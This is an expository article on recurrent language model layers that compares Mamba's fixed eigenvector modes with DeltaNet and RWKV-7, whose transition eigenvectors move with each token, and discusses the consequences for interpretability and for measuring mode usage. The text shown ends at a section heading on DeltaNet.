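# Fixed and moving eigenvectors in recurrent language models: Mamba compared with DeltaNet and RWKV-7

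## Recurrent state, transition matrices and shared eigenvectors

A recurrent language model reads text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and carries what it keeps from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory called the *state*. In transformers, the more common design, attention layers instead hold a separate entry for every earlier token and compare each new token with all of them, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent layers avoid this quadratic growth, but they have to fit all the earlier text into the same fixed set of numbers.

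Mamba, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are recurrent layers that multiply the state by a matrix at every token and then add a new term. They differ mainly in this matrix. In Mamba, the token determines how fast each component of the state fades, but the components that fade independently are the same for every token. In the other three, the token also determines the directions along which the state shrinks, so those directions can change from one token to the next. This difference matters a good deal for working out what a model's memory holds.

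Models in current use contain these layers. Qwen3.5 9B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, according to Qwen's model card. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Kimi Delta Attention, a close relative of Gated DeltaNet. Mamba layers appear on their own in the Mamba models and alongside attention in Nvidia's Nemotron hybrids. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) studies both groups of models. RWKV-7 is the name of both a layer and the language models that its developers built from it.

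### The recurrence

In its simplest form the state is a column of $N$ numbers, $h_t$, and the layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

The $N \times N$ *transition matrix* $A_t$ acts on the existing state. The vector $b_t$ is what the current token adds to the state, and $C_t$ turns the state into the layer's output $y_t$. All three depend on the current token, and in some designs on a few tokens before it, but not on the state. In older recurrent networks such as the LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous state, so the update is nonlinear in the state. Here the update is linear apart from the added $b_t$, so linear algebra applies directly.

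Starting from an empty state and unrolling the recurrence gives

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\, b_s .$$

The product in front of $b_s$, with the latest transition on the left, is the *transport product*. What token $s$ wrote can reach a read at token $t$ only through this product. What remains of the write therefore depends on which tokens came in between, and also on their order unless the transitions commute, meaning that they give the same product in any order.

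DeltaNet and RWKV-7 carry a matrix instead of a column:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t .$$

Each token writes its value $v_t$ to the address given by its key $k_t$, with write strength $\beta_t$, and reads from the address given by its query $q_t$. $S_t$ has one row per key channel and one column per value channel. If the memory holds only the pair $k v^{\top}$ and $k$ has length one, a query equal to $k$ returns exactly $v$. With many pairs, a query returns a sum of the values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) treats this interference between overlapping keys as the central weakness of purely additive memories. The delta rule, which gives DeltaNet its name, reduces this interference by reading what the memory already holds at a key and replacing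 part of it.

For questions about eigenvectors the matrix-valued state adds nothing new. Column $j$ of $S_t$ obeys

$$s_t^{(j)} = A_t\, s_{t-1}^{(j)} + \beta_t v_{t,j}\, k_t ,$$

which is the vector recurrence again, and $A_t$ is the same for every column. The value channels are so many parallel copies of one memory, each with its own content, all passing through the same transition, and the eigenvectors in question are directions in key space. Orientation is a trap when one compares papers. Cerruti and colleagues put values along the rows and keys along the columns, so their transitions multiply from the right, and one has to transpose their equations to get the ones above.

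Mamba-2 also fits the template. In the equations *GHOST* (2026) gives, the state of each head (one of several parallel memories in a layer) is a matrix, and the transition at every token is a single number times the identity matrix.

### Eigenvectors, for one matrix and for a family

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

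The matrix $A$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(0.9, 0.9)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$, so these two directions are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying a state by $A$ scales the amount of each eigenvector separately, but it mixes the state's two entries, because the off-diagonal 0.2 adds 0.2 times each entry to the other. For example, the state $(3,1)$ consists of 2 units of $(1,1)$ and 1 unit of $(1,-1)$. One multiplication by $A$ leaves 1.8 units and 0.5 units, which add up to $(2.3, 1.3)$. If $Q$ is the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors, then $Q^{-1} A Q$ is diagonal, with 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal. A matrix for which such a $Q$ exists is *diagonalizable*.

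Some matrices are not diagonalizable. The shear $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ is defective, meaning that it has too few eigenvector directions to be diagonalized (one instead of two). A rotation by a right angle has two complex eigenvectors but no real ones, so it is diagonalizable only if complex numbers are allowed.

A recurrent layer, however, applies a different matrix at each token. Suppose some tokens produce $A$ and others produce

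$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$B$ has the same eigenvectors as $A$, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3. The amounts of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ in the state therefore shrink separately under any sequence of $A$ and $B$, and only the rates vary. A direction that every transition only rescales is called a *mode* of the state. Now suppose some tokens produce $C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ instead. $C$ has the same eigenvalues as $A$, but its eigenvectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. It turns $(1,-1)$ into $(0.9,-0.5)$, which is 0.7 units of $(1,-1)$ plus 0.2 units of $(1,1)$, so some content has moved from one of $A$'s eigenvectors to the other. No pair of directions avoids this mixing for both $A$ and $C$.

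The *commutator* $AC - CA$ detects the problem without any search for eigenvectors. For $A$ and $B$ it is zero. For $A$ and $C$ it is

$$AC - CA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

### When one basis serves every token

A family of matrices is *simultaneously diagonalizable*, meaning that the same $Q$ diagonalizes every member, exactly when each member is diagonalizable and every pair commutes. Horn and Johnson prove this in their textbook *Matrix Analysis* (2013).

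That a common basis forces the matrices to commute is easy to see: diagonal matrices commute, since multiplying them only multiplies the numbers in matching places, and changing the coordinates back does not disturb this. For the converse, let $A$ and $B$ commute and let $v$ be an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Then

$$A(Bv) = B(Av) = \lambda\,(Bv),$$

so $B$ never carries a vector out of the eigenspace to which it belongs. If that eigenspace is a line, $Bv$ has to be a multiple of $v$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of both matrices. If it is larger, $A$ acts on it as plain multiplication by $\lambda$, any basis inside it suits $A$, and one is free to choose a basis of eigenvectors of $B$. Further matrices refine the choice in the same way. A language model can produce endlessly many transitions, but at most $N^2$ of them are linearly independent, and a basis that serves those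 serves all their combinations too.

Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, a single-author preprint, applies the theorem to sequence models. The family there consists of every transition that the layer can produce, over all inputs and all steps. When it passes the test, the coordinates $\hat h_t = Q^{-1} h_t$ obey

$$\hat h_t = \Lambda_t \hat h_{t-1} + Q^{-1} b_t, \qquad y_t = C_t Q\, \hat h_t ,$$

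with $\Lambda_t$ diagonal and the outputs exactly as before. By this criterion Mamba 1, 2 and 3 have a common eigenbasis (Mamba 3 only over the complex numbers, because it rotates pairs of coordinates), whereas DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 have none for generic weights. The qualifier is needed: a DeltaNet whose keys all lay along one line would pass. Little of this rests on the preprint's authority, since the theorem is old and anyone can work out the commutators by hand.

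The condition is far stricter for these layers than for their predecessors, which applied one constant matrix at every step. Terzić, Hersche and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* that any single real matrix can be made diagonalizable over the complex numbers by an arbitrarily small change to its entries, so a layer with a constant transition loses almost nothing by being diagonal. When the matrix depends on the token, all the matrices must share eigenvectors, and small changes no longer help. Rochau explains that the commutator of two matrices varies continuously with their entries, so if it is not zero, it stays nonzero under any small enough change.

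### Why interpretability researchers want a fixed basis

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network's internal numbers represent. Much of their work consists of labelling a component, following its value through a text, and deleting it to see what the model can no longer do. This assumes that it is the same component at token 500 as at token 5.

When the transition matrices share an eigenbasis, each coordinate of the state in that basis, $\hat h_t$, evolves independently of the others. The value of coordinate $i$ is the sum of what earlier tokens added to it, with each contribution multiplied by that coordinate's eigenvalues at all later steps up to $t$. A researcher can therefore trace a high value of coordinate $i$ to particular earlier tokens without looking at the rest of the state.

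Suppose a researcher subtracts the $(1,1)$ part from a state that contains one unit each of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. If the following tokens produce only $A$ and $B$, the $(1,1)$ part stays at zero until a token writes to it again. If the next token produces $C$, 0.2 units of $(1,1)$ return immediately, though no token wrote them, and the experiment no longer measures what the researcher intended. Moving eigenvectors cause the same problem for pruning. GHOST selects parts of Mamba-2's hidden state and truncates them, which makes sense only if a part that contributes little at one token is still the same part later.

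Even when the transition matrices share eigenvectors, the modes are independent only in how the memory evolves. The readout $C_t$ may still mix them all.

### Shared eigenvectors, privileged bases and readable coordinates

Shared eigenvectors across transitions do not guarantee that the architecture privileges those coordinates. Even if it does, some of the coordinates may not mean anything.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea of a *privileged basis* with an example that lacks one. Applying a random invertible matrix $M$ to a network's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that come next gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates, so there is no reason to inspect the original coordinates individually. A basis is privileged when something in the architecture breaks this symmetry, typically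 an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. It need not be the basis in which the programmer stores the numbers. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an experiment with activation functions that single out other directions, and after training the activations clustered around those directions instead.

Diagonal transitions with a separate rate for each coordinate privilege a basis. Most changes of coordinates would put nonzero entries off the diagonal, which the architecture does not allow, and only reordering or rescaling the coordinates keeps the transitions diagonal. In Mamba-2, the transition is one number times the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector at every token. The transitions therefore share every eigenvector but single out no basis. If Mamba-2's state has privileged coordinates, they must come from elsewhere, such as the activation function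 that the layer applies to its write and read vectors. Conversely, RWKV-7's per-channel decay distinguishes the channels even though its transitions have no common eigenbasis.

Training can also make coordinates stand out when nothing in the architecture favors them. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found this in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The paper tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which normalizes its updates coordinate by coordinate. In a follow-up on a 12-million-parameter model, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam, which supports this explanation.

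In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in twelve released models, including Mamba models with 130, 370 and 790 million parameters. They matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated unit of another, then rotated the coordinates at random, which preserves all distances between representations, and matched again. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all twelve pairs of models. The native axes also did worse than the best rotation they could find, so they describe the axes as "partially canonical". They measured the hidden representations of each layer, not the recurrent state, so the results are at most suggestive for the state.

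A shared eigenbasis does not establish what each coordinate means. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a privileged basis only a minimal condition for asking whether a single coordinate is interpretable. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition, and individual coordinates then respond to several unrelated features. This can still happen with a shared eigenbasis because Rochau's criterion restricts only the transitions, not the writes. A token may therefore put information about grammar, topic and punctuation into the same mode. That information would all decay at the same rate, and the mode would be uninterpretable even though it is isolated from the others.

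*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* gives another example from the residual stream. Removing the largest coordinates from Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 took away 85% and 94% of the vector's squared length and changed every answer the models had got right (37 and 32 respectively). In Mamba-1 and Nemotron, the largest coordinates made up only about a fifth of the squared length, and most answers survived their removal (22 of 27 and 43 of 47). The dominant coordinates of Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 stand out from the rest, but it is hard to see what single concept they could represent when every answer depends on them. They may only set the vector's scale.

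## Mamba: the step size rescales fixed modes

Mamba's recurrence descends from control theory, in which a state changes continuously and a computer samples it at intervals. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, start from the equation

$$\frac{dh}{d\tau} = A h + B x ,$$

where $x$ is the value in one channel of the layer's input. Mamba-1, the first version, keeps a separate state for each channel, a column of 16 numbers in the released models. The matrix $A$ is diagonal, with negative entries $a_1, \dots, a_N$ that training sets and that then stay the same for every token.

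### From a differential equation to a transition matrix

To turn the equation into a recurrence over tokens, suppose that token $t$ lasts for a time $\Delta_t$, the *step size*, and that everything on the right-hand side except $h$ stays constant while it lasts. Without input, the state at the end of the step is the old state multiplied by a matrix exponential, so the transition matrix is

$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A) = I + \Delta_t A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_t^2 A^2 + \cdots .$$

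Powers of a diagonal matrix are diagonal, and in each diagonal place the series adds up to an ordinary exponential:

$$A_t = \operatorname{diag}\big(e^{\Delta_t a_1}, \dots, e^{\Delta_t a_N}\big).$$

The input adds the write $b_t$. Gu and Dao give an exact formula for it, but the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses the simpler $\Delta_t B_t x_t$, which *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives as an Euler approximation. The approximation affects only the write. Rochau proves that the exponential transition is exact for every positive step size, provided the inputs stay constant during the step.

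Multiplying the $i$-th coordinate axis by $A_t$ scales it by $e^{\Delta_t a_i}$, so the axis is an eigenvector for any step size, and $\Delta_t$ affects only the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors would also be fixed if $A$ were $Q \Lambda Q^{-1}$ with a full matrix $Q$. The $k$-th power in the series would be $Q \Lambda^k Q^{-1}$, so the series would sum to $Q \exp(\Delta_t \Lambda) Q^{-1}$, and the columns of $Q$ would be eigenvectors for every token. The eigenbasis is fixed because the token contributes only one number, which multiplies a constant matrix.

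Take $A = \operatorname{diag}(-1, -0.1)$ and two tokens with step sizes 0.5 and 2. Their transitions are

$$\exp(0.5A) = \operatorname{diag}(0.607,\ 0.951), \qquad \exp(2A) = \operatorname{diag}(0.135,\ 0.819).$$

After both tokens, in either order, the state retains 0.082 of its earlier content in the first mode and 0.779 in the second. The order does affect how much of each token's own write remains. If the token with step 2 comes second, it multiplies the other token's write by 0.135 in the first mode and 0.819 in the second. If it comes first, the other token multiplies the step-2 token's write by 0.607 and 0.951.

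The layer computes the step size as $\Delta_t = \log(1 + e^{z_t})$, where $z_t$ is a linear function of the layer's input at that token plus a learned constant. The result is always positive. A mode with $a_i = -1$ then has the decay factor

$$e^{-\Delta_t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_t}},$$

which is a sigmoid, the function that older recurrent networks use for their gates. Gu and Dao initialize the diagonal of $A$ to $-1, -2, \dots, -N$. With 16 modes, training therefore starts from the factors $g, g^2, \dots, g^{16}$, where $g$ is the sigmoid above. They initialize the learned constants so that step sizes start between 0.001 and 0.1. A step of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.905 for the slowest mode and 0.202 for the fastest, and a step of 0.001 gives 0.999 and 0.984.

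The token also determines the write vector $B_t$ and the read vector $C_t$, but not $A$. Gu and Dao considered making $A$ depend on the token too, but left this out for simplicity. They hypothesized that performance would be similar because $A$ affects the model only through the product $\Delta_t A$. If a diagonal $A$ depended on the token, its modes would still be the coordinate axes, but their decay rates could vary independently of one another.

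### Only the total step size matters

Multiplying exponentials of the same matrix adds their exponents, so the transport product between a write at token $s$ and a read at token $t$ is

$$A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} = \exp\big((\Delta_{s+1} + \cdots + \Delta_t)\,A\big).$$

One token with a step of 2.5 does the same to older content as a hundred tokens with steps of 0.025. One can think of the step sizes as placing the tokens on a time axis, at $\tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \Delta_t$. Mode $i$ of a channel then holds

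$$h_{t,i} = \sum_{s \le t} e^{a_i(\tau_t - \tau_s)}\, \Delta_s B_{s,i}\, x_s .$$

To trace a mode's value back to earlier tokens, a researcher needs the writes and one running total of the step sizes for each channel.

All modes in a channel share one step size, so no text can erase a slow mode while preserving a fast one in the same channel. In the example, the logarithms of the two factors after both tokens are $-2.5$ and $-0.25$. Their ratio is 10 to 1 for every text, because the total step cancels. A text that halves the slow mode therefore leaves 1/1024 of the fast one. Each channel has its own step size, so the same token can produce a long step in one channel and a short one in another.

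Fixed modes also make it easy to predict the effect of editing the state. Suppose a researcher adds $\delta$ to mode $i$ at token $s$ and leaves the text unchanged. At token $t$, that mode differs by $e^{a_i(\tau_t - \tau_s)}\,\delta$ from what it would have been, and the layer's other modes are unchanged. Since $a_i$ is negative, the difference shrinks. In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) prove the more general result that the maximal Lyapunov exponent of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which bounds the rate at which nearby states can separate, is never positive. They wanted to know whether rounding errors from low-precision arithmetic could grow exponentially over a long text, and the theorem rules this out within the recurrent layer.

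### Gated linear attention, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

Several related layers also have fixed modes but differ in which eigenvalues a token can produce. In the table, $N$ is the number of entries in one column of the state.

| Layer | Transition | What the token determines | Common eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | $\operatorname{diag}(e^{\Delta_t a_1}, \dots, e^{\Delta_t a_N})$ | one step size per channel | the coordinate axes |
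| Gated linear attention | $\operatorname{diag}(\alpha_{t,1}, \dots, \alpha_{t,N})$ | $N$ separate decay factors | the coordinate axes |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_t I$ | one decay factor per head | every direction |
| Mamba-3 | $\alpha_t$ times rotations of coordinate pairs | one decay factor and $N/2$ angles | two complex vectors for each pair |

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, do without a step size and compute every decay factor directly from the token:

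$$S_t = \operatorname{diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

Each entry of $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so a token can produce the factors (0.9, 0.2), which keep most of the first mode and clear most of the second. The Mamba channel in the example cannot produce these factors because its second factor is always larger than its first. In both cases the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes and the transport product is diagonal, but with $\alpha_t$ it depends on $N$ running products instead of one running sum. RWKV-6, the predecessor of RWKV-7, has a gate of the same form.

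Gated linear attention also treats the columns of its state alike, but Mamba-1 does not. Mamba-1's channels correspond to the value columns of a matrix state, and each has its own $A$ and step size, so the layer applies a full table of different decay factors at every token. Yang and colleagues point out that computing with this table cannot use a GPU's matrix-multiplication units, which in practice limits the size of Mamba-1's state. Their gate is a compromise between a full table and a single factor. In their tests on models with 340 million parameters, one token-dependent factor per head improved substantially on RetNet, an earlier layer with a constant decay, and a separate factor for each key channel improved the results further.

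In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) gave each Mamba-2 head a single decay factor, which they describe as giving up slight expressive power for much more efficient training. Their implementation runs 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba-1's and allows a state at least 8 times as large. Liang and Song (2026) observe in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* that the state of a Mamba-2 head changes length but not direction between writes. Every direction is therefore a mode of the head, and all its modes decay at the same rate, so timescales can differ only between heads. In a Mamba-1 channel whose decay rates all differ, only the coordinate axes are modes.

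Mamba-3 keeps a single decay factor per head and adds rotations. The state consists of pairs of coordinates, and each token rotates each pair by its own angle:

$$A_t = \alpha_t \begin{pmatrix} R(\phi_{t,1}) & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & R(\phi_{t,N/2}) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{pmatrix}.$$

Lahoti and colleagues added the rotations because a layer with real, non-negative eigenvalues can't solve even simple state-tracking tasks, such as telling whether a count is odd or even. The token sets the angles but not which coordinates are paired. Rotations of the same plane commute, since turns of 90 and 30 degrees add up to 120 degrees in either order. For every angle $\phi$, the rotation $R(\phi)$ has eigenvectors $(1, -i)$ and $(1, i)$, with eigenvalues $e^{i\phi}$ and $e^{-i\phi}$. All of Mamba-3's transitions therefore share a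 complex eigenbasis, and a token changes only the size and angle of the eigenvalues.

In real coordinates, the state divides into pairs that never exchange content. Within a pair, content moves back and forth between the two coordinates, so a researcher who followed only one of them would see a stored value disappear and return. The rotation angles of successive tokens add up, so Lahoti and colleagues rotate the write and read vectors by the angle accumulated so far instead of rotating the state. The recurrence then needs only the scalar decay. In Mamba-3, the write can also use the previous token's input, but this doesn't change the transition.

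A fixed basis does not appear to make a layer worse at ordinary language modelling. In Lahoti and colleagues' comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models, Mamba-3 scored an average of 0.6 percentage points higher on downstream tasks than Gated DeltaNet, whose eigenvectors can move. A fixed basis also does not require a single decay factor. Rochau's HybridMamba combines a separate decay rate for each coordinate with Mamba-3's rotations, and its transitions still commute.

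To test how much trained Mamba-3 models depend on the angles, Liang and Song set them to zero in groups of consecutive layers in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped substantially on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a word from the preceding passage, but recall of facts changed little. The old content of the state also became more aligned with new writes, and the state grew larger, which suggests that the rotations keep successive writes from accumulating in one direction. Setting a learned quantity to zero can damage a trained model in other ways, so their comparison of models trained from scratch is stronger evidence. With 444 million parameters, the model with rotations scored 13.22 on LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks, against 10.61 for the model without them. With 187 million parameters, the rotations gave no benefit (9.53 against 9.76). The angle at which a pair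 holds its content therefore seems to matter, at least in larger models, and recording only the size of each pair would miss it.

### Splitting a channel's output by mode

Because Mamba-1's modes are fixed and separate, it is possible to measure exactly how much each one contributes to the output. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, writes the output of one channel as

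$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{t,i} + f_t, \qquad m_{t,i} = g_t\, C_{t,i}\, h_{t,i} .$$

The gate $g_t$ is a number that scales the channel's whole output, and $f_t$ is the part of the input that bypasses the state.

Any layer with a linear readout allows such a sum at a single token. Mamba-1's diagonal transition matters when one removes a mode throughout a text, because the other modes keep the values they had and the channel's output changes by exactly $m_{t,i}$ at each token. If the transitions mixed the coordinates, removing one would also remove its later contributions to the others, and the sum would no longer give the effect of the removal.

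The squared error from dropping a set of modes follows from a table of their products over a window of text:

$$\text{error} = \sum_{i,j\ \text{dropped}} G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_t m_{t,i}\, m_{t,j} .$$

The terms with $i \neq j$ are necessary because modes can cancel. Suppose one mode contributes 1 to the output at each of four tokens and another contributes $-1$. Dropping either alone gives a squared error of 4, but dropping both gives $4 + 4 - 4 - 4 = 0$. With 16 modes, the table has 136 distinct entries for each channel and window. These are enough to compute the error for any of the 65,536 subsets without running the model again.

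Bhattacharya checked the method against the reference implementation. For Mamba-1, the reconstructed outputs had a relative error of at most $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Bhattacharya also compared the predicted errors with those measured after masking modes in the running layer. Across 4,464 configurations in five models, the median relative deviation was about one in a million. This second check is not fully independent, because the reference code cannot mask single modes and the masked run has to use the same decomposition. However, the identity is simple algebra, and the first check shows that the code applies it to the right quantities.

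### The important modes change with the text

Bhattacharya used the method to test whether the same modes matter most in every text. The study covered the five released Mamba-1 models (130 million to 2.8 billion parameters), two Mamba-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, whose layers have the same diagonal form as Mamba-1's. The layer measurements used 96 windows of 1,024 tokens, divided equally among English prose, code and technical text. Each channel kept half of its modes, 8 of 16 in Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba and 64 of 128 in Mamba-2.

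The study compared two ways of choosing these modes. Both rank modes by energy, the sum of a mode's squared contributions over a window. A *static* selection averages the energies over half of the windows and uses the same modes for all the other windows. A *same-window* selection chooses modes separately for each window, using that window's energies. The migration ratio is the output error of the same-window selection divided by the output error of the static selection. The ratio would be close to 1 if the same modes mattered in every window.

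At the most affected layer of each model, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the static selection made roughly twice the error. The median over the band of strongly affected layers in the smallest Mamba-1 model was higher, at 0.70, and the ratio approached 1 in the last layers of the smaller Mamba-1 models. In the affected band, five to eight modes carried most of a channel's energy, compared with about two at either end of the network.

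The method itself produces part of the gap. The same-window selection is made using the text on which its error is measured, so chance variation alone would push the ratio below 1. Bhattacharya therefore also compared the selected sets directly. They differed more between kinds of text than within one kind in all 368 layers, but the median factor for each model was only 1.15 to 1.32. A pilot value of 1.28 was below Bhattacharya's preregistered threshold of 1.5. This comparison is evidence for migration, but the measured effect is modest.

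### What causes the migration

As a stronger test of the cause, Bhattacharya replaced one signal at a time ($B_t$, $C_t$ or $\Delta_t$) with its average over the texts, recomputed the modes' contributions, and measured the migration ratio again. The table gives medians over the affected band for Mamba-1 and over all layers for Mamba-2.

| | Mamba-1 130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
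| Nothing frozen | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write vector $B_t$ frozen | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read vector $C_t$ frozen | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step size $\Delta_t$ frozen | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Freezing the write vector $B_t$ almost eliminates the migration, while freezing the step size hardly changes it. The test also makes hindsight less of a concern, because the same-window selection is based on the text itself in every row and still gains little when $B_t$ is constant. However, freezing $B_t$ may also remove some of the chance variation that gives hindsight an advantage.

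The equations make this result plausible. All modes of a channel share the same step size, so a larger $\Delta_t$ increases every mode's write by the same factor, and only their decay rates make the modes respond differently. $B_t$ has a separate entry for each mode, so it can direct a token's content into some modes and away from others. In Mamba-2 the decay is also uniform within a head, so the step size cannot directly favor one coordinate over another.

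The write vector $B_t$ appears to be necessary for the migration, but much of its effect depends on a read vector that varies with it. With $B_t$ free to vary and the other two signals frozen, the ratio was 0.87, only about a third of the way from 0.96, the ratio with $B_t$ frozen, to the original 0.70. Bhattacharya's description of $B_t$ as "both necessary and largely sufficient" therefore seems too strong.

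The finding also matters for pruning, because some pruning methods rank modes by how active their step sizes are. Bhattacharya tried such a ranking on the smallest Mamba-1 model and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing half of the modes raised perplexity from 12.4 to 52.5 with this ranking, but only to 14.2 with the static energy ranking.

### What the measurement leaves open

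The same-window selection gives an upper bound on what choosing modes by context could achieve. A model cannot use it while generating text, because it requires energies from tokens that do not exist yet. In the smallest Mamba-1 model, the same-window selection reached a perplexity of 11.84, better than the complete model's 12.38. This improvement vanished when Bhattacharya chose the modes using the first half of each window and scored the second half. This more realistic selection recovered 25% of the same-window advantage over the static set in the 130-million-parameter model and 18% in the 790-million-parameter model.

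Using one set of modes for each kind of text recovered only 2% to 6%, which counts against the idea that a channel has one group of modes for code and another for prose. A linear classifier identified the kind of text from a layer's mode energies with 99.7% accuracy, but prose, code and technical text are easy to tell apart. Most changes in which modes mattered happened within a single kind of text, over a few hundred tokens.

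The error formula also holds only inside one layer. Removing modes changes the input of every later layer, so Bhattacharya had to run the model to measure the effect on its predictions. In Mamba-2, the formula doesn't give the error in even one layer's final output, because a normalization step after the recurrence divides the outputs by their common size. Changing one mode's contribution therefore rescales all the others. The decomposition is still exact up to that step.

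The Mamba-2 measurement has another problem, unrelated to normalization. Mamba-2's transition favors no basis, so the measured "modes" are just the coordinates in which the program stores the state. Rotating these coordinates and adjusting $B_t$ and $C_t$ to match would leave the model's outputs the same but could change the energies, the selected sets and the migration ratio. The Mamba-2 numbers are still useful for pruning, which has to remove stored coordinates. But they are weaker evidence about the model's own units of memory than the Mamba-1 numbers, unless something outside the transition favors the stored coordinates.

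### Fixed modes without fixed uses

Each Mamba-1 mode is fixed, but what enters it and how much of it reaches the output depend on the text. Researchers can therefore track the same mode across passages, but a mode that is important in one passage may be unimportant in another or hold a different kind of information. A label for a mode therefore needs to be tested on varied texts.

The problem is greatest for the modes with the longest memory. Bhattacharya sorted modes by how many tokens they take to decay and measured how inconsistently each one belonged to the top 8, from 0 if it was always in or always out to 1 if it was in half the time. The score was about 0.28 for fast modes and 0.78 for the slowest tenth, in both the 130-million and the 790-million-parameter model. A slow mode adds up many writes that $B_t$ has directed there, so its content depends on much more of the preceding text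 than that of a fast mode, which holds little more than the latest token's write. The windows were only 1,024 tokens long, so it is unknown whether the slow modes become even less consistent over longer texts.

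## DeltaNet: each token's key sets the direction that is erased

In Mamba, old content leaves the state only by decaying, and a token cannot clear one mode of a channel without shrinking the others. DeltaNet has no decay. Instead, each token erases some of what the memory holds along the direction of that token's key and leaves everything orthogonal to the key unchanged. The key changes from token to token, so the erased direction changes too.

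*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) introduced the rule behind this layer. The paper showed that linear attention, which adds $k_t v_t^{\top}$ to the state at every token, is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network programs the weights of another as it reads the input. In this view the state $S$ is a weight matrix that maps keys to values, and each token supplies one training example. Plain addition ignores the value the matrix already returns for the token's key. Schlag and colleagues replaced it with the delta rule, published by Widrow and Hoff in 1960, which changes the weights in proportion to the error in that value.

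### One gradient step on the recall error

Reading the memory at $k_t$ returns $S^{\top} k_t$. The error in recalling $v_t$ from $k_t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert S^{\top} k_t - v_t \rVert^2 ,$$

and its gradient with respect to $S$ is $k_t\,(k_t^{\top} S - v_t^{\top})$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\beta_t$ therefore gives

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t k_t\,(k_t^{\top} S_{t-1} - v_t^{\top}) = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

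The transition matrix is $A_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}$. The review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) matches the value to the target in the original delta rule, the key $k_t$ to the input and the write strength $\beta_t$ to the learning rate. DeltaNet computes the write strength for each token as a sigmoid of a linear function of the layer's input.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* that linear attention also takes a gradient step, but on a different loss, $-v_t^{\top} S^{\top} k_t$. The gradient of this loss does not depend on how far the memory's output $S^{\top} k_t$ is from $v_t$.

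If $k_t$ has length one, a read at $k_t$ just after the update returns

$$S_t^{\top} k_t = (1-\beta_t)\, S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t + \beta_t v_t ,$$

a weighted average of the old value and the new one. Suppose the memory has a single value channel and returns 10 at some key. A token with the same key, the value 4 and a write strength of 0.5 changes this to 7. Linear attention would add 4 and return 14.

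The update also changes the results for other queries that overlap with the key. For a query $q$, the result changes by $\beta_t\,(q \cdot k_t)$ times the difference between the new value and the old one. In the example, a query with overlap 0.6 returns 1.8 less than before, and a query orthogonal to the key returns the same result.

### The key as eigenvector

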